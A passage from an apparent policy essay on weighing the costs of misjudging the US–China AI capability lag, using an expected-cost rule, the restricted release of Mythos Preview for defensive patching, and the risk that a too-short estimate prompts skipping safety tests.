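The government can still make a sensible decision by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. If it overestimates the lead, attackers will reach the hospitals before the repairs do. If it underestimates the lead, it will pay for emergency work that wasn't necessary. Let *p* be the probability that the lag is shorter than six months, *L* the damage from the attacks and *R* the extra cost of emergency repairs that would prevent them. Emergency repairs are worth paying for if

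p × L > R

If the attacks would cost ten times as much as the emergency repairs, the government should pay for the repairs whenever *p* is above 10 per cent, which it almost certainly is, given AISI's range. If the attacks would cost only twice as much, *p* has to be above 50 per cent to justify the repairs, and the available estimates don't show whether it is.

Defenders faced a real deadline of this kind with Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026 so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. A defender who read CAISI's eight-month figure in May as a forecast would have expected a Chinese equivalent around December, but GLM-5.3 came out in August.

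In other decisions, underestimating the lead can do more harm than overestimating it. A government that believes China is about to overtake it might let its own developers skip safety tests to save two months. If the lead was really eight months, there was time for the tests and the risk was unnecessary. The House committee's three-month estimate in 2025 could have encouraged that mistake, since Epoch AI estimated an average lag more than twice as long for 2023 to 2025.
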